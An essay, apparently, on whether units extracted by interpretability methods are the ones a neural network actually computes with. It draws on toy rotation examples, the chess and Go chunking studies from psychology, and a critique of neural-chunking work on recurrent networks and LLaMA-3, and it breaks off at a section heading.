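# Whether extracted interpretability units are the units a network actually computes with

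## What it means for a network to compute with a unit

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but not the method the network learns, which exists only as a very large collection of numbers. To make sense of these numbers, researchers divide the network's internal activity into smaller pieces and study those. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this task as carving a network "at its joints" and counts finding the joints among the field's central unsolved problems.

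An extracted unit is a piece of a network's activity or weights that an analysis method has singled out. A functional unit is a piece that the network's later computation uses as one thing, so describing the computation in terms of that piece is accurate. Every analysis method returns pieces of some kind, so the fact that a method returned a unit is little evidence that the unit is functional. An extracted unit can be easy to name and useful for summarising the activity without being functional. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method happened to give good results.

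### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and together they form an activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A language model's input is a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers add their results to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

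The most obvious candidate for a unit is the neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation vector, usually after a nonlinear function has been applied. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers have turned to directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of coordinates, such as equal parts of two neurons. From here on, a feature means a candidate unit made up of a direction and its strength on each input. Researchers hope that a concept such as "written in French" corresponds to one direction, whose strength rises when the text is French. Barez and colleagues regard this correspondence as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

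Treating directions as candidate units also allows more candidates than there are neurons. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of the features that overlap with it.

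Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h, which equals the first minus the second. If h is 1, the first feature is on; if h is −1, the second is on; and if h is 0, neither is. This fails only when both are on, because h is then also 0. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand. Two rare features can therefore share one dimension with few errors. It is less certain that large language models do this. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed responses can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

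### Changing the activity

Watching activations can only reveal correlations. To learn more, researchers intervene by changing some internal activity and observing the effect on the output. An ablation removes a unit by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think using the average is slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

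Patching replaces a unit's value with the value it had on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the Colosseum prompt with some activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the replaced activations are related to the landmark. This doesn't show that they are related to the sentence being in English, because both prompts are in English. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead would test for that. Patching only tests for what differs between the two inputs, so carelessly chosen inputs can test for a different property from the one the experimenter meant to study.

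Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more likely to refuse a request when added and less likely when removed.

### Three claims about a unit

Reports about units tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the unit can be decoded, that it has a causal effect, and that later computation uses it as one thing.

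Decodability is the weakest criterion. A quantity is decodable if some rule, called a probe, can compute it from the activations. The researcher supplies the probe, and the network may contain nothing like it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its middle layer has three neurons, with the values i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the value of the second neuron. A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j exactly on every input, but that value has no effect on the output because the network multiplies it by zero.

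Whether a probe succeeds also depends on what kind of rule the researcher allows. For the two features that share one number, Shi and colleagues calculate that a probe with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, while no linear probe can account for more than half of the variation in either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions the eye as a natural example. The signals leaving the retina contain the information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing.

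The claim that a unit has a causal effect is stronger, since it concerns the rest of the network as well as the activations. The first neuron in the adding network has no causal effect, because changing it does nothing. Decodability and causal effect also differ in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which split an image into tokens, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that showed the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

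The middle-layer result means that the claims do not follow a strict logical order, since something can pass a harder test and fail an easier one. Shi and colleagues give the same warning about their own scale of six claims. Each successive claim does commit the researcher to more about how the network works.

The claim of functional use is the strongest, and *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes a case that shows why. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use the colour and the shape independently. A method that minimises the number of active units will produce four units, one for each combination, because then only one unit is active at a time instead of two. Deleting the "red square" unit will change what the network does with red squares, so the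 unit has a causal effect. But no later step treats red squares as a category. Anything the network does with redness has to appear twice in a description built from the four units, once for squares and once for circles.

Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An experiment can show that a component matters without settling which of several accounts of what it does is correct. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, a researcher can conclude that interventions there affect refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new attempts to bypass refusal.

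Negative results are also hard to interpret, because some networks contain backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A small effect after an ablation may therefore mean that the unit does little or that a backup has compensated for its loss.

### One vector, two descriptions

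A network with two activations shows how reconstruction and ablation can both mislead. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 1) and the next layer computes max(0, first coordinate − 2). The output is 1, and the second coordinate does not affect it.

We can also describe the same vector using axes rotated by 45 degrees, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Its coordinates on these axes are (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.83, and (3 − 1)/√2, about 1.41. Rotating the axes does not change the network's activity. In the original coordinates, the vector's components along the rotated axes are (2, 2) and (1, −1), which add up to exactly (3, 1).

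Setting each component to zero in turn gives the following.

| Component removed | Vector that remains | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 1 |
| First original coordinate | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Second original coordinate | (3, 0) | 1 |
| First rotated component | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Second rotated component | (2, 2) | 0 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the vector without error, so we cannot use reconstruction to choose between them. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof that the same holds in any number of dimensions. If the columns of a matrix W are the directions of the units, all of length one and at right angles, then the reconstruction of a vector h is WWᵀh. Rotating the units by any orthogonal matrix Q turns W into WQ. The new reconstruction is WQQᵀWᵀh, which equals the old one for every h because QQᵀ is the identity. A linear probe that can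 use all the coordinates also does equally well on both sets. The sets differ only in their individual coordinates, which are what a researcher would like to call units.

The ablations are misleading. Removing either rotated component takes the output to zero, so each component passes the test for a causal effect. This happens because the two components contribute 2 and 1 to the first original coordinate, which has to exceed 2 before the output rises above zero, so neither contribution is enough alone. A researcher who had only the rotated description could report a small circuit of two cooperating parts, and all the ablations on (3, 1) would support that report.

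Some of the effect does not depend on the choice of direction. Removing the second rotated component moves the vector by 1.41. Moving it the same distance in a random direction reduces the output to zero a quarter of the time. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a control based on this idea to estimate how much of an ablation's effect would follow from any disturbance of equal size in the same place.

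Patching works better here, but only with the right inputs. If a second input has the vector (5, 4) and an output of 3, copying its first original coordinate into the first run gives (5, 1) and an output of 3, the same as the second input's. Copying its first rotated coordinate instead gives (5.5, 3.5) and an output of 3.5, which matches neither input's output and is evidence against the rotated description. But if the second vector had been (5, 3), both patches would have given 3, because (3, 1) and (5, 3) differ only along the first rotated axis.

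With two numbers and one formula, anyone can see from the formula which coordinate matters. This is harder in a large layer. The Apollo Research post describes a hypothetical layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function occupies ten dimensions of activity, but later layers may use only one direction out of the ten. The other nine are by-products of the calculation, though they are present in the activations, relate to the same subject matter, and may look just as interpretable. Choosing the simplest description of the activity does not solve this, because the simplest description can differ from what later layers use, as it does with the coloured shapes.

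The choice of description matters when people explain, monitor or edit a network. An explanation in rotated units makes a simple rule look like an interaction between the two components. If the vector changed from (3, 1) to (3, 5), the first rotated coordinate would double from 2.83 to 5.66 while the output stayed at 1, so someone monitoring that coordinate would get a false alarm. Deleting the same component from (3, 1) would switch the output off, but it would also change the second original coordinate from 1 to −1 and disturb anything else that depended on it.

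A monitor can be useful without tracking a functional unit, as long as what it tracks stays correlated with the behaviour of interest, but that correlation may break on new inputs. Finding the right unit also doesn't guarantee a good edit. Barez and colleagues stress that even a mechanism confirmed by experiments may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

We still need to know which measurements would tell the two descriptions apart when nobody knows the answer beforehand. We can check the toy network against its formula, but a large language model has no such formula, at least not in a form that a person can read off. Psychologists faced this problem much earlier, when they proposed that chess players remember a board in chunks, groups of pieces stored and retrieved as one item. They had to find out whether the chunks were in the players' memory or only in the analysis.

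## Chess and Go players' chunks: how psychologists tested them

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, published a study of how chess players think in 1946. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how deeply they searched, but he did find one in memory. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, masters could put almost every piece back on an empty board, while players below master level did much worse. When the same number of pieces stood on random squares, the masters lost their advantage.

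Chase and Simon (1973) tried to explain this in *Perception in Chess*. People can hold only a few items in short-term memory, and the results with random boards suggested that masters have the same limit. If a master has room for about five items and remembers twenty pieces, each item must cover four or five pieces. Chase and Simon proposed that masters have built up chunks in long-term memory, and that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which gives access to all of its pieces. If they were right, a chunk is a functional unit of the player's memory.

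Twenty pieces can be divided into five groups in a great many ways, most of which have nothing to do with how a player remembers the board. Chase and Simon therefore needed a way to find the boundaries between chunks, and then a reason to believe that the boundaries were real.

### Copying a board and recalling it

Chase and Simon tested three chess players: a master, a class A player (a strong club player) and a beginner. They took positions from published games, half of them middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces and half endgames with 12 to 15. They also made random boards by moving the pieces of real positions to random squares.

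Each player did two tasks. In the copying task, the position stood on a second board to the player's left, and he rebuilt it on the board in front of him, looking back as often as he liked. In the recall task, he saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon videotaped both tasks so that they could time the gap between placing one piece and the next to a tenth of a second.

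On the first attempt to recall a middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. The gap was smaller in the endgames, where they placed about eight, seven and four. On random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

The random boards serve as a null baseline. The pieces, viewing time and rebuilding task were the same, so a better general memory or more practice at handling chess pieces should have helped the master there too. His advantage must therefore depend on how the pieces were arranged. He also did better when the arrangement made more sense to him. Some of the original positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he couldn't get the sense of them. On nine further positions without this problem,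 his score rose from 62% to 81%.

He recognised four of the nine new positions. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the other five, so he was not simply remembering famous games.

### From glances to pauses to chess relations

To find out which pieces form a chunk, which the random boards don't show, Chase and Simon started with the copying task because they could see when the player looked back at the original. They assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance, so they treated pieces placed after a single glance as one chunk and each new glance as a boundary between chunks.

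The gaps between pieces placed within one glance seldom exceeded two seconds. When the player looked back between two pieces, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the class A player and 3.5 for the beginner. Players in the recall task had nothing to look back at, so Chase and Simon used pauses instead, assigning two successive pieces to the same chunk if the pause between them was under two seconds and to different chunks if it was longer.

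At this point the chunks were only extracted units, since anyone can cut a sequence of timed actions at its long pauses. Chase and Simon needed a measurement that did not depend on timing, and they took one from the chessboard.

For every pair of pieces placed one after the other, Chase and Simon recorded which of five relations held: one piece attacks the other, one defends the other, they stand on adjacent squares, they have the same colour, or they are the same type of piece. Only 16 combinations of these relations are possible, including the case where none holds. Chase and Simon calculated how often each combination occurred within and between glances, and after short and long pauses. They also calculated its frequency among all possible pairs of pieces on a board, which is the frequency expected if a player placed the pieces in random order.

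Four of the 16 combinations show the pattern:

| Relation between successive pieces | Within one glance | Pause under 2 s | Between glances | Pause over 2 s | All possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 3.1% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Adjacent pieces of the same colour and type, one defending the other (mostly pawn chains) | 23.0% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Adjacent pieces of the same colour and type, no defence (mostly pawns side by side) | 16.4% | 21.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
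| Adjacent pieces of the same colour but different types, one defending the other | 15.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% | 19.0% | 4.7% |

If short pauses and single glances both pick out chunks, their columns should match. The columns for long pauses and new glances should also match and be closer to the figures for all possible pairs. Across all 16 combinations, the two within-chunk columns correlated at .89 and the two between-chunk columns at .91, while correlations between a within-chunk column and a between-chunk column ranged from .10 to .23. The between-chunk columns also correlated strongly with the figures for all possible pairs, at .81 and .87, but the within-chunk columns did not correlate with them at all.

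This is a boundary effect, and the predictions could easily have failed. If players paused only because they were tired or hesitant, the pieces on either side of a long pause should have been as closely related as any others. If glances and pauses reflected different processes, their columns might not have matched. Moving the cut-off to two and a half seconds gave essentially the same results.

The last row of the table fits less well. Adjacent pieces of different types, one defending the other, were almost as common after long pauses as after short ones, and about four times as common as among all possible pairs. Chase and Simon proposed that players use the pieces already on the board to prompt their memory for the next chunk. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and if it is right, consecutive chunks are not independent.

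The boundary effect shows that players place pieces in groups, but it can't show on its own that the master has learned groups that others lack. The three players had nearly identical patterns of relations between pieces, with correlations between players of .91 to .95 in the recall task. The same kinds of relation appeared within glances even when players copied random boards. A row of pawns looks like a group to a beginner too. To show that the master has learned distinctive groups, we also need the skill difference and the random boards.

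The master's chunks do fit the idea of learned patterns. He produced 77 chunks of two or more pieces over 14 positions, and 60 of them contained a pawn chain, a castled king or a cluster of pieces of the same colour. Most of these were standard formations that any experienced player has seen many times.

The master recalled more chunks than the weaker players, contrary to one prediction. If everyone has the same short-term memory capacity, a master's chunks should be larger than a beginner's, but he should not recall more of them. The first chunk he placed in middle-game positions was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But he also recalled 7.7 chunks per position, against their 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into something larger or fill in some pieces from general knowledge of chess.

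### What errors add

The players' mistakes partly support the second suggestion. Players usually placed what they knew first, and did so quickly. Errors came mostly towards the end, after long pauses, and involved pieces that had few relations to the pieces placed before them. By then the players, especially the master, often seemed to be working out where a piece should stand rather than remembering where it had stood.

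De Groot had calculated that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right on average by setting up a typical position, so a correct placement is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. To limit this problem, Chase and Simon stopped counting chunks once a player paused for ten seconds or more and then made mostly errors, or made errors with a series of pauses of at least five seconds. They also checked that the results for chess relations stayed the same when they counted only correctly placed pieces.

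Errors also allow a more direct test of whether memory retrieves a chunk as one thing. If it does, players should tend to get all of a chunk's pieces right or all of them wrong. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) describes a study in which Andreas Gold and Klaus Opwis counted how often players got both pieces of a pair right or both wrong, then grouped the pieces that tended to be right or wrong together. The groups were much like those found from pauses, and included castled positions, pawn chains and common arrangements on the back rank.

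This method does not use timing, so it avoids many of the objections to pauses. However, a player can also place two pieces correctly by guessing, if both stand where a player would expect them. Guessing would be less of a problem with lists of words that experimenters have taught people to group, and *The emergence of all-or-none retrieval of chunks in verbal serial recall* (2023) applies the same criterion to verbal material.

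### Repeating the experiment with a mouse

Chase and Simon studied only three players, so chance could have had a large effect on their results. The master among them was also in his forties and out of practice. Players using real pieces can pick up several at once, which could produce short gaps that have nothing to do with memory. Chase and Simon had noticed that the shortest gaps, of half a second or less, came almost entirely from players picking up several pawns or rooks together. They reported the same results when players named the pieces aloud or wrote them on a diagram, but left the details for a later paper.

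Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment with 26 players: five masters, nine experts and 12 class A players. The players saw the boards on a computer screen and placed the pieces with a mouse, selecting each one separately, so they couldn't pick up several at once. In the copying task, the screen showed one of the two boards at a time, and players had to click to switch between them. Gobet and Simon subtracted the time each player took to move a selected piece to its square from the recorded times.

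After this correction, 79.5% of the gaps within a glance were under two seconds, compared with 1.11% of the gaps between glances. The two-second boundary, which was based on three people handling wooden pieces, therefore also worked well for a larger group using different equipment.

Masters recalled 92% of the pieces in game positions, experts 57% and class A players 32%. On random boards the figures were 19%, 14% and 12%. The differences on random boards were not statistically significant, but Gobet and Simon note that other studies consistently find a small advantage for stronger players. Randomising the board therefore appears to remove most of the masters' advantage, but not all of it.

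The correlations between the patterns of chess relations were as follows:

| Patterns compared (game positions) | Chase and Simon | Gobet and Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Within one glance and pauses under 2 s | .89 | .92 |
| Between glances and pauses over 2 s | .91 | .95 |
| Within one glance and between glances | .12 | .53 |
| Pauses under 2 s and pauses over 2 s | .23 | .41 |

In the larger study, the high correlations were even higher, and the low ones rose too. Pairs within a chunk still differed from pairs across a boundary, but less sharply than in the 1973 data.

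Gobet and Simon also checked how often the two measures agreed on individual pairs of pieces. They classified each pair once by its pause and once by its chess relations, counting two or more relations as a sign of the same chunk. In the recall of game positions, the two methods agreed on 74% of pairs, but two unrelated methods with the same totals would have agreed on about 64%, because short pauses and closely related pairs were both common.

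In the same counts, 77% of pairs had two or more relations after a short pause, compared with 43% after a long one. This difference shows that pauses are related to how players group pieces, but it is too small to establish with confidence whether two particular pieces belong to the same chunk.

The average number of relations falls steadily as the pause gets longer, with no sudden change at two seconds. It is about 3.1 for pauses of around half a second, 1.9 at around two seconds and 1.4 at more than four. This gradual decline could come from two overlapping kinds of pause, one within chunks and one between them. It could also come from a memory without sharp boundaries, in which some pieces are more strongly connected than others.

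Another result makes it less clear how much chess knowledge the short pauses reflect. Gobet and Simon tested which relations between pieces predicted the length of a pause within a chunk. Type, colour and adjacency together accounted for 63% of the variation, and attack and defence added nothing significant. Someone who knows no chess can see whether two pieces are close together and look alike. Gobet and Simon reply that attack and defence are comparatively rare, and that closeness, colour and type matter to the meaning of a chess position as well as to its appearance. Both points are fair, but the evidence that chunks are learned then comes mostly from the random boards and the skill difference.

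### The slowing objection

People recalling a list tend to slow down as they go, which could make chunks appear where there are none. Most gaps early in recall would be under two seconds, so the method would produce large chunks at first and small ones later. Chase and Simon did find that chunks shrank over the course of a recall.

Gobet and Simon defined chunks by the relations between pieces instead of by timing, assigning successive pieces to the same chunk if they shared two or more relations. As players placed 30 pieces, the time between placements grew by about 50% within chunks and doubled between chunks. The chunk theory explains this difference, which slowing alone does not. A player who has already recalled the most obvious chunks has to search longer for the next one, while the pieces inside a chunk should stay easy to retrieve.

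The objection still applies to the fixed cut-off. If a gap that lasts 1.4 seconds early in recall grows by half later on, it becomes 2.1 seconds, and the method would split a chunk it would have kept whole earlier. The sizes of late chunks are therefore less reliable than those of early ones.

### Templates, and the size of a chunk

The two studies differed most on chunk size. The 1973 master's largest chunk in a position was typically five pieces and never more than seven. In the later study, where players used a mouse, masters' largest chunks averaged 16.8 pieces, and some masters recalled an entire position as a single chunk. The number of chunks varied little with skill in the later study, with masters recalling less than one chunk more than class A players. The original theory had predicted this, but Chase and Simon had not found it.

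Gobet and Simon had already revised the theory to allow for large chunks. One reason was that players recalled a board almost as well when they did another task between seeing it and recalling it. If the labels for chunks were only in short-term memory, the other task should have displaced them. Some of the information must therefore reach long-term memory within seconds, faster than the original theory said anything new could be stored there.

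Under the revised account, called template theory, chunks that a player sees very often develop into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that usually appear in a familiar type of position, and slots for what varies. Players need long practice to build a template, but they can fill a slot in seconds with a single piece or a smaller chunk. Template theory also lowers the estimated capacity of visual short-term memory from about seven chunks to three. A master should therefore recall a few very large chunks, some of more than 15 pieces.

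Some players had used the wooden boards and others the computer, so the difference in chunk size might have come from the players. Gobet and Clarkson (2004), in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested the same 12 people on both. Four were masters, four class B players and four novices.

People recalled as many pieces correctly on the computer as on the wooden board, but the apparent chunks differed greatly in size and number. In game positions, the masters' largest recalled chunk averaged 14.8 pieces on the computer and 7.5 on the wooden board. Every group recalled fewer than three chunks on average on the computer, while on the wooden board masters averaged 4.5 and class B players 4.8.

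Gobet and Clarkson conclude that large chunks appear broken up because a player can hold only a few pieces in his hand, and the pause while he picks up more looks like a boundary in memory. Most of their results fit this explanation, but not all of them do. They had expected the hand to limit chunks on the wooden board to four or five pieces, but the masters' chunks in recall were much larger.

The opposite explanation is that the mouse joins separate chunks together. A player might think of the next chunk while still moving the last piece of the current one, which would remove the pause between them. A reviewer raised a version of this objection to the 1998 study. Gobet and Simon replied that thinking ahead should make all the gaps similar and so hide the chunks altogether, and that there is no reason for it to lengthen masters' chunks more than other players'. The reply is reasonable, but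 it depends on assumptions about how players divide their attention, which neither study measured.

The two-second boundary misses many glances on wooden boards, the type for which Chase and Simon devised it. When players copied from these boards, 42.6% of the gaps that included a new glance were under two seconds, compared with none on the computer. Gobet and Clarkson think this is because a player at a real board can glance across while carrying a piece.

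The computer copying task had a different drawback, because it gave players time to learn new groupings. They sometimes studied the position for as long as 45 seconds before placing a piece. When they looked for more than three seconds, chunks tended to be larger the longer they looked, with correlations between .52 and .71. Shorter looks showed no such relationship, yet 67% of the masters' chunks after these looks still had at least four pieces, compared with 12% of the novices'. Some large chunks were therefore probably in memory before the test, while others may have formed during it.

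The studies consistently found that players group pieces and that stronger players remember larger groups, but the size of the groups remains unsettled. For the same masters, with the same accuracy of recall, one method gave an estimate of about seven pieces per group and another gave 15.

### Overlapping groups in Go

The pause method failed more seriously in Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. In *Skilled perception in Go*, Reitman (1976) applied the method to a master and a beginner, who copied and recalled patterns of stones. No single pause length produced consistent and accurate chunks for either player.

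To get a separate measure of how players grouped the stones, Reitman had them circle the ones that belonged together. Most groups had two or three stones, and a stone could belong to more than one group.

The method cannot identify overlapping groups. Suppose a player sees two groups, one made up of stones A, B and C, and the other of C, D and E. He places each stone only once, perhaps in the order A, B, C, D, E. If he pauses after C, the method gives the groups A, B, C and D, E, and misses that C belongs to both. If C reminds him of D straight away, he may not pause, and the method gives one group of five. Changing the pause cut-off cannot help, because cutting a sequence into pieces never puts the same stone in two of them.

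Chess may have the same problem to a lesser degree. Gobet and Simon describe an experiment by Michelene Chi, who asked chess players to circle groups of pieces and found that some groups overlapped. Her players took about three seconds to place a piece when they switched from one circled group to another, and about one and a half seconds within a group, which supports the two-second boundary as an average. Gobet and Simon accept that overlapping and nested chunks make it seriously difficult to divide a position into exact chunks. They argue that this matters much less for comparing relations within and between chunks across many pairs of pieces, which is how both they and Chase and Simon used the method.

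Gobet and Clarkson got a less encouraging result when they asked their players to circle groups. In game positions, the circled groups averaged 3.9 pieces, while the chunks from the copying task averaged 9.8. 79% of circled groups fell inside a chunk with at most one piece left over, but by the same measure only 35% of chunks fell inside a circled group. Masters did not circle larger groups than novices. Gobet and Clarkson suggest that players understood the instructions differently and had lost interest by then, since they had to mark 28 boards at the end of a long session. Alternatively, the groups people can point to may not be the groups they use to recall a board.

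Reitman later stopped using pauses to identify chunks. McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) call pauses "intolerably variable" from one trial to the next, and infer chunks from the order of recall instead. They have someone recall the same material several times and look for items that the person always recalls next to each other, even when the overall order changes. A single pause might be long because the person's attention wandered, but a group that stays together over many recalls is harder to put down to chance.

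Psychologists failed to find the boundaries of chunks in Go, but that does not weaken the case that players learn some kind of grouping. Skilled Go players, like skilled chess players, remember meaningful positions better than weaker players do. Egan and Schwartz (1979) found that skilled electronics technicians remembered circuit drawings better than novices did, and that scrambling the symbols removed the advantage. The random-board control has worked in several fields where nobody could be sure of the exact units.

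### No one intervened on a chunk

All of this evidence is behavioural. The experimenters measured when people placed pieces, where they put them and what mistakes they made, and then inferred what was in memory.

Some experiments changed what players saw or heard. Gobet and Simon describe one by Neil Charness, who read out the pieces of a position one at a time. Players remembered most when he grouped the pieces by the relations that Chase and Simon had identified, less when he went column by column, and least when he used a random order. Peter Frey and Peter Adesman showed positions on six slides of two seconds each, with each slide adding about four pieces. Players recalled more when each slide added a chunk than when each slide added pieces by column or when they saw the whole position for 12 seconds. In other experiments, players recalled less when the experimenters showed a mirror image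 of a position or shifted its pieces across the board, which suggests that a chunk includes the squares its pieces stand on.

These experiments show that the way the input is grouped affects memory, which pauses alone cannot show. But they changed the input, so the chunk in memory was still an inference. Psychologists cannot ablate one stored chunk to see whether the player forgets exactly its pieces, or patch in another chunk to see whether the player places its pieces on the board.

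The lack of such a test matters because a memory without chunk labels could produce many of the same results. Suppose a player's memory holds only links between pairs of pieces, stronger for pairs he has often seen together, and he recalls a board by following the strongest link from each piece to the next. He would recall the closely related pieces of a pawn chain in quick succession, without ever treating the chain as one item, and pause when he ran out of strong links. He would tend to get pieces in the same cluster right or wrong together, and he would have few strong links to help him on a random board.

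The best behavioural evidence against this alternative is the limit on the number of chunks. Players of very different strength all recalled about three groups, though the groups differed greatly in size. A memory with room for about three labels would explain this, whereas there is no obvious reason to expect it from a memory made only of links. But the figure of three depends on the two-second boundary and on the computer version of the task, and it rose to between four and five when the same players used a wooden board.

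## Recurring activity patterns extracted from recurrent networks and LLaMA-3

Researchers can record all of a neural network's internal activity and overwrite any part of it, which psychologists could not do with a chess player. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, February 2025) borrows the idea of chunking from psychology and looks for chunks in trained networks. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, May 2025) extends this work.

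The patterns come from two kinds of network. The first is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. It had only 12 hidden neurons and learned to predict the next letter in artificial sequences. The second is LLaMA-3-8B, a transformer language model from Meta with about eight billion weights.

Wu and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the activity of a well-trained network should mirror the structure of its training data, which they call the reflection hypothesis. If a word recurs in the data, some pattern of activity should recur in the network. This hypothesis is about how activity resembles data, so it could be true even if later computation never used the recurring patterns as units. On their project page, they go further and say that chunks "aren't just correlations", because inducing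 one changes what a network produces.

They define a chunk by a subset C of the neurons, an average activity h̄ over those neurons, and a tolerance Δ. An activation vector h with d numbers belongs to the chunk if

‖h_C − h̄_C‖² / d ≤ Δ,

where h_C is the part of h that lies in C. Geometrically, the chunk is a ball around the average, and neurons outside C can take any value. The definition does not mention what the network does next, so any region that the activity often visits can count as a chunk. By this definition a chunk is an extracted unit, and the experiments have to show whether it is also a functional one.

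### Discrete sequence chunking

The first of three extraction methods, discrete sequence chunking, is for small networks. It turns a network's activity into a string of symbols and looks for symbols that often occur together, much as some text compression programs do.

In a hypothetical example, a network with two neurons reads the sequence EEABCEABCEEABC. The first neuron is near 0.9 on A and B and near 0.1 on C and E, while the second is near 0.9 on B and C and near 0.1 on A and E. The method clusters each neuron's values separately, which here gives each neuron a low cluster, labeled 0, and a high cluster, labeled 1. Writing the two labels side by side turns E into 00, A into 10, B into 11 and C into 01.

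These four strings are the starting vocabulary. The algorithm counts neighbouring pairs, merges the most frequent ones above a threshold into new vocabulary items, rewrites the sequence and repeats. It never merges the most frequent string, which it treats as a resting state. The following example uses a threshold of three and one merge per round.

| Round | Merged | Sequence after the merge | Items |
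|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 00 00 10 11 01 00 10 11 01 00 00 10 11 01 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 and 11 | 00 00 [10 11] 01 00 [10 11] 01 00 00 [10 11] 01 | 11 |
| 2 | [10 11] and 01 | 00 00 [10 11 01] 00 [10 11 01] 00 00 [10 11 01] | 8 |

The algorithm has found ABC, but E followed by A (00 10) also occurs three times, as often as A followed by B. Only the rule about the resting state keeps E out of the chunk. Without that rule, the algorithm would merge E with ABC and return EABC, which also occurs three times. The boundary before A therefore comes from the algorithm's design and has no basis in the network's activity.

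In this example, running the algorithm directly on the letters would give the same chunks, because each string stands for one letter. In a real network, one letter can produce several strings, so the chunks can reflect something the network adds. But agreement between the chunks and the words in the training sequence is weak evidence about the network, because the words also make certain letters follow each other often. Chase and Simon checked their pauses against relations on the chessboard, which they had measured without using time. Wu and colleagues report neither a comparable second measure nor a comparison of their boundaries with boundaries shifted by a letter.

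### Decoding the small networks

Wu and colleagues trained their recurrent networks on three kinds of sequence: ABCD repeated without a break, ABCD scattered among Es, and ABCD scattered among random Es, Fs and Gs. They converted the hidden states to strings and made a look-up table from strings to letters. On test sequences, the table gave the correct current letter every time.

This shows that the current letter is decodable from the state, which the network's design nearly guarantees. Wu and colleagues give an update rule with no nonlinear function in it. If we split their weight matrix into a part A that acts on the old state and a part B that acts on the new letter, the rule is

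hₙ = A hₙ₋₁ + B xₙ + b.

The new letter xₙ enters the state directly, so even in an untrained network with random weights, each letter would push the state in its own direction.

By the same formula, recurring input is enough to produce recurring activity in a network whose memory fades. Suppose the network reads ABCD twice, starting from two different states. The letters add the same amounts both times, so after four letters the runs differ only by their original difference multiplied four times by the formula's A. If each multiplication halves the difference, a sixteenth of it is left. Any network of this type with fading memory will therefore pass through nearly the same states whenever it reads ABCD, whether or not it has been trained.

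A fading memory may also explain why the published look-up table has 12 strings for E but only one each for A, B, C and D. Wu and colleagues presume that the network uses the extra states to tell apart Es in different contexts. Seven of the 12 strings appear in the table after D. Between consecutive strings in this group, 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 and then 3 digits change, and the last string differs by one digit from a string that appears just before A. If the table lists strings in the order in which they first occurred, this looks like the network's state settling down after ABCD. The network may use the number of Es since the last word, but a fading memory would produce the extra strings even if it didn't.

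### Trained and untrained networks

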